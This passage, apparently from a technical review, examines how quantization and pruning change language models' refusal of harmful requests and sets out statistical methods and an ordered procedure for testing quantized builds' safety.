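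Pruned models had cosines of 0.34 to 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this difference explains why quantization is safer than pruning. Their results for Llama 2 7B chat only partly support that:

| Version | Cosine with original direction | Plain harmful requests answered | Requests with an adversarial suffix answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | no figure | no figure |
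| AWQ | 0.996 | no figure | no figure |
| Wanda pruning, general text | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda pruning, safety text | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Pruning of smallest weights | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |

The two versions with the lowest cosines behaved very differently, and there are no attack results for the quantized builds. Some of the low cosines may also come from the method, which selects the most effective layer and token position separately for each model. For the pruned versions of Llama 2, it selected a different token position and sometimes a different layer.

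Kadadekar did measure refusal in the same builds. In the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds of the 51-row audit, the cosine was above 0.97 every time, even in builds whose measured refusal rate had fallen by more than 20 points. Kadadekar compared the seven hidden-danger builds with the others on this and three other internal probes:

| Probe | Result | p-value for separating dangerous builds |
|---|---|---|
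| Change in uncertainty about the first token | no difference | 0.606 |
| Cosine of the refusal direction | above 0.97 in every build | 0.606 |
| Change in the model's confidence | no difference | at least 0.788 |
| Rounding error in neurons that respond to harmful prompts | 1.39 times that in other neurons | 0.979 |

The extra error in the last row is statistically significant (p < 0.000001), but it was about as large in the safe builds as in the dangerous ones. It could contribute to a loss of refusals without determining which builds lose them.

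These null results come from comparing only seven builds with four, and two of those four had lost refusals as well as quality. The probes also compared originals and builds in the same software, but the refusal tests apparently did not. If that difference caused some of the measured losses, the probes would correctly detect nothing wrong inside the models.

A model can also refuse less often even when the cosine is high. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 2, and the average activation is 3 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. If rounding lowers every activation by 1.5, the averages become 1.5 and −2.5. The difference between them remains 4 and the cosine remains 1, but the average harmful prompt no longer triggers a refusal. Kaya measured this kind of movement directly, and it only weakly predicted changes in compliance.

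### From the cache to the weights

Dilution applies to any kind of quantization because it results from how the metric averages, regardless of where the rounding error enters. Ordinary builds have not been shown to diverge more at the start of a refusal than elsewhere. Measuring KL divergence at those tokens in a set of quantized builds would show whether they do.

The outlier explanation has the best experimental support but is the least likely to carry over to weight quantization. In the cache study's usual setup, all of a token's channels in a layer share one scale. Weight formats already give each small group of weights its own scale, which limits the damage from an outlier and resembles the grouped scales that repaired Gemma-2-9B's cache. Large activations could still magnify errors in the weights they multiply, which is the problem AWQ addresses, but nobody has shown that refusal is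 especially affected by this.

The subspace argument could in principle apply to weights, but its central quantity has not been measured for either weights or cache. The argument also assumes random noise, which fits weights poorly because a weight's rounding error is the same for every prompt and can push many refusals in the same direction. In Kaya's mirrored copies, reversing the error turned a shift towards refusal into a shift away from it, which fits this pattern.

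## What predicts safety loss better, and how should a build be tested?

Perplexity and KL are usually averaged over text that contains few refusals, and neither shows whether a build will refuse more or less. Other methods measure refusal more directly, but they differ in how much work they require. In the table, a "pass" means the model processes a prompt once without writing a reply.

| Method | Original model runs | Build runs | Judge needed |
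|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-wording screen | replies to harmful prompts | replies to harmful prompts | no |
| Original's margins | one pass per prompt | nothing | no |
| Internal danger recognition | one pass per prompt | one pass per prompt | no |
| Direct test | replies to harmful and harmless prompts | replies to the same prompts | yes |

### Screening for changes in wording

Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. In the 51-row audit, builds that lost refusals also began their replies in more varied ways. Kadadekar turned this pattern into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which compares four features of a build's replies with the original's:

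- the share of replies that start with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of replies
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when replies are spread evenly over many of them
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

For each feature i, let Δfᵢ be the change from the original to the build. Kadadekar rescales the size of this change so that the smallest in the audit becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and calls the result φᵢ. The score is a weighted sum:

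RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each feature's weight is proportional to the strength of its correlation with lost refusals. The number of different openings had the strongest reported correlation, at 0.78. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk, and any other build goes on to a direct safety test.

This cutoff sent all ten flagged builds (the nine hidden dangers and the near case) to a safety test and left 23 of the audit's 45 quantized builds as low risk. With only ten builds to detect, the 95% Wilson interval for the true detection rate extends down to 0.72. Even this bound is optimistic, because the ten builds come from only five models and are not independent.

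Kadadekar also tuned the score on the same builds used to test it. Recalculating the weights and scaling with each build left out in turn gave the same result. However, each recalculation still included other builds of the same model and kept the same features and cutoff. Leaving out a whole model at a time would be a harder test.

A much simpler rule does about as well on the same data. Sending every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build to a safety test would also catch all ten and leave 22 builds as low risk instead of 23. This rule is also fitted to the audit, but it doesn't require any model replies. RTSI would have to outperform it on new models to justify the extra work.

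A build's RTSI may also partly predict errors in detecting refusals. The audit's flags came from a keyword list, and the unusual wording that raises the score also makes such a list miss refusals.

RTSI needs both models' replies to harmful prompts, so the only step it saves is having a judge label them. Someone who already has the replies could add that step and measure refusal directly.

### Using the original's margins

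A model that gives 99% of its probability to words that open a refusal should withstand more rounding error than one that gives them 55%. Testers might therefore be able to use these probabilities in the original model to predict, before quantizing it, which refusals will break.

Razan and Shivam (2026) tested this idea in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* by comparing how random weight noise and real 4-bit rounding affect the margin at the first token of a reply. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that broke, but the noise model predicted too few flips.

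Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to the summary in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, they propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. Kaya adds that the effect differs between kinds of decision, so a figure measured on exam questions may not apply to refusals. Shrinking a margin towards zero cannot reverse a decision by itself, but it makes it easier for something else, such as noise or a constant shift, to push the margin past zero.

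In studies of other decisions, flips also concentrate at small margins. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 9-billion-parameter model gave its top choice a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for 90% of the choices that changed in the Q4_K_M build, so an unsure choice was about 46 times as likely to change as a more confident one. Hua, Lotfi and Chen report a smaller ratio in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, the conference version of their bias study, with uncertain responses 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

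Quantization can occasionally change even choices the original model made with high confidence. The same Q4_K_M build changed one choice to which the original had given a probability of 0.94. A build in NVFP4, another 4-bit format, changed 11 of the 18,125 choices on which the original was at least 90% confident.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tried to predict the number of flips as well. It studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can train chat models on the better ones. If m is the original's margin between two replies and rounding adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, then

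chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of flips occurred where the margin was less than 2σ. The formula was less reliable for language models that act as judges. It predicted too few flips in two of six settings, and for a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B it predicted 23.6% when the true figure was 37.6%. That build reversed decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ, which normal noise should almost never do.

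The main limitation of using the original model's margins to choose a build is that they are the same for every build, so they cannot show which of two builds is safer. Estimating σ requires running each build, and even then σ does not indicate whether refusal will rise or fall. Kaya's mirrored copies showed that errors of equal size can move refusal in opposite directions.

Margins are more useful for choosing test prompts, since requests near the refusal boundary reveal changes sooner. But a test made up only of requests that the original model barely refuses would be biased. A build could lose refusals on it but not gain any, so even a harmless 8-bit build would appear less safe. The test should also include harmful requests that the original barely answers, and its results should be kept separate from the refusal rate on an ordinary set.

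### Reading danger recognition from inside the model

*Silent Alarm* proposes a score that needs one pass per prompt and no judge. At the last token of the prompt, the method estimates which words each layer has made available for the reply and counts those related to safety, such as words about risk or illegality. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means the model does not separate the two groups, and a drop after quantization suggests it distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones less well.

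The approach takes little compute, but a model can detect a dangerous request and still comply, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The score also depends only on the order of the counts, so it would miss an equal drop on every prompt, as would the cosine of the refusal direction. Kadadekar's internal probes, which were different measurements, failed to separate dangerous builds from the others. Such a score should therefore not replace a test of behaviour.

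### Changing what quantization preserves

Some quantization methods adjust a model before rounding so that the build's outputs stay close to the original's. Wee and colleagues changed the target of that adjustment to preserve the effect of safety training. Their method uses the chat model's probabilities p, the base model's probabilities b and the build's probabilities q. At each position it selects two sets of 500 tokens. T contains the tokens that the chat model considers most probable, and D contains those on which the chat and base models differ most. The contrastive alignment loss, averaged over the sample text, is

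loss = KL(p, q on T) − α KL(b, q on D)

Each KL rescales the probabilities to sum to one within its set. The first term pulls the build towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. The strength of that push is controlled by α, which is set at 0.75.

The table compares this loss with OSTQuant, the method it builds on. Weights and activations are both quantized to 4 bits.

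| Model | Perplexity, without → with | SafetyBench, unquantized | SafetyBench, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.29 → 8.41 | 62.6 | 57.5 → 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.28 → 7.56 | 50.0 | 48.9 → 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 8.18 → 8.23 | 69.4 | 66.5 → 66.8 |

In all three models the safety score rose while perplexity got slightly worse, so choosing by perplexity would have favoured the build with the lower safety score. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B is probably overstated, because Wee and colleagues compared settings on that model's SafetyBench scores and the published setting is the highest-scoring one. Scores ranged from 58.1 to 60.1 as α varied, with no steady trend. Ordinary KL over the whole vocabulary scored 58.0, and measured against that the gain falls to 2.1 points. The gains of 0.8 and 0.3 points on the other two models are a fairer guide, and both are smaller than the variation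 between settings.

The method is also delicate. When the researchers applied both terms to the full vocabulary with α at 1, perplexity rose to 69,031. An appendix argues that this version of the loss is lowest when the build matches the chat model, but it has no lowest value. For each token v, the loss contains the term

−( p(v) − α b(v) ) log q(v)

If the chat model gives a token less than α times the base model's probability, the loss keeps falling as the build's probability for that token approaches zero. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the loss while ruining the model. Limiting each term to the most probable tokens did not prevent this, and perplexity rose to 210,176. With α at 1, only the published version stayed stable, with a perplexity of 8.43. Its second term uses the tokens on which the chat and base models differ most.

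The method adds little computing time. Optimising Llama 2 7B took about 26 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. The method needs the base model and 128 samples of Wikipedia text, but no harmful prompts. Its safety evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so a build made this way still needs a refusal test.

### Testing refusal directly

A direct test runs the same prompts through the original model and the build, then compares the labels prompt by prompt. Suppose the build loses L refusals and gains G. If quantization has no net effect, each changed label is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates how often L + G fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as observed. Prompts with unchanged labels do not affect the result.

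With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals and gained 44. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 60% of the time. In Llama-3.2-3B's default 4-bit build, 54 labels changed towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

The number of prompts needed depends on churn as well as on the size of the shift. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula to quantization. Code each prompt as −1 for a lost refusal, +1 for a gained one and 0 for no change. If ρ is the churn and δ the net shift, this value has variance ρ − δ², which is at most ρ. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts n should be about

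n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ρ / δ²

Kaya found 18% churn in two of three models at 4 bits. At that rate, detecting a 5-point shift requires 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.05² = 565 prompts, or about 560 with the exact variance.

| Churn | 10-point shift | 5-point shift | 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | impossible | impossible | 590 |
| 8% | impossible | 250 | 1,570 |
| 18% | 140 | 560 | 3,500 |

The net shift cannot exceed the churn. At 18% churn, the audit's 220 prompts would be enough to reliably detect a shift of about 8 points or more. With only 100 prompts, the shift would have to be at least about 12 points.

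The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and that each model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Ten rewordings of one request contain less information than ten separate requests, and random sampling adds churn. Judge errors also add churn, and they shrink the measured shift. If a judge mislabels a random 5% of replies, the number of prompts needed to detect a 5-point shift at 8% true churn rises from about 250 to about 620.

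The prompt template must also stay the same. When Zhuang and colleagues tried three templates on 50 exam questions, accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points, while the largest change from quantization in their tests was 3.2 points. They had not kept the individual answers, so they could not measure churn or run a paired test on their own results. They recommend reporting how many answers change in each direction so that readers can check the assumed churn.

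A small test can easily miss a loss, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that a build is safe. Kaya therefore treated a build as equivalent to its original only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lay entirely within 5 points of zero. With 560 prompts and 18% churn, that interval extends about 3 points either side of the estimate, so the measured shift must be smaller than about 2 points for the build to pass. Five points may still be too generous for a service that receives many harmful requests, but with that much churn, 560 prompts could never establish equivalence at a 2-point limit.

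An 8-bit build helps detect faults in the test. It should show little or no net shift, so a large shift suggests a problem with the template, software or judge. A small shift may be chance, as Kaya's 8-bit results showed.

These tests take little computing time. At the speeds in llama.cpp's documentation, a Q4_K_M build of Llama 3.1 8B would generate 560 replies of 128 tokens in about 17 minutes. The 16-bit original would take about 41 minutes, but it needs to run only once, however many builds are tested. A 2-point test with 3,500 prompts would take the build about 1.7 hours. Judging replies and checking labels take extra time, but for a model this size, computing time is a weak reason to rely on a proxy.

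### An ordered procedure

Kadadekar recommends treating quality and safety tests as parallel requirements, because testers might otherwise skip the safety test when a build scores well on quality. They can still measure perplexity and KL first if they use them only to reject builds.

1. Before looking at any results, fix the prompts, template, software, judge and largest acceptable loss of refusals. Estimate churn from a small pilot and calculate the number of prompts. Include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in similar numbers, to measure over-refusal.
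2. Run the original and an 8-bit build on all the prompts, using the software that will run the final build. Keep every reply and label. If the 8-bit build shifts substantially, find out why before going further.
3. Measure perplexity and KL for each candidate build on one fixed text, and discard the broken ones. A loose limit is enough, such as a 20% rise in perplexity, although that figure comes from tests of cache quantization. Do not use small differences in either metric to rank the builds that remain.
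4. Run the remaining builds on the same prompts. For each one, report refusals lost, refusals gained, the net shift and its confidence interval, with the harmful and harmless prompts separate. Correct for the number of builds tested, since with twelve harmless builds the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level could be as high as 46%.
5. Have people label the replies whose label changed, along with a random sample of the others, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample is necessary because a judge can miss the same kind of harmful reply in both models.
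6. Reject any build whose confidence interval includes a loss larger than the limit, or test it on more prompts. Among those that pass, choose by quality, size and speed. If the choice depended on small differences in refusal, repeat the test on new prompts, because the best result among several builds is partly luck.
7. Test again after any change to the quantization method, its settings or the software. Kaya found no measurement that predicted which 4-bit builds would shift, and recommends 8 bits where memory allows.
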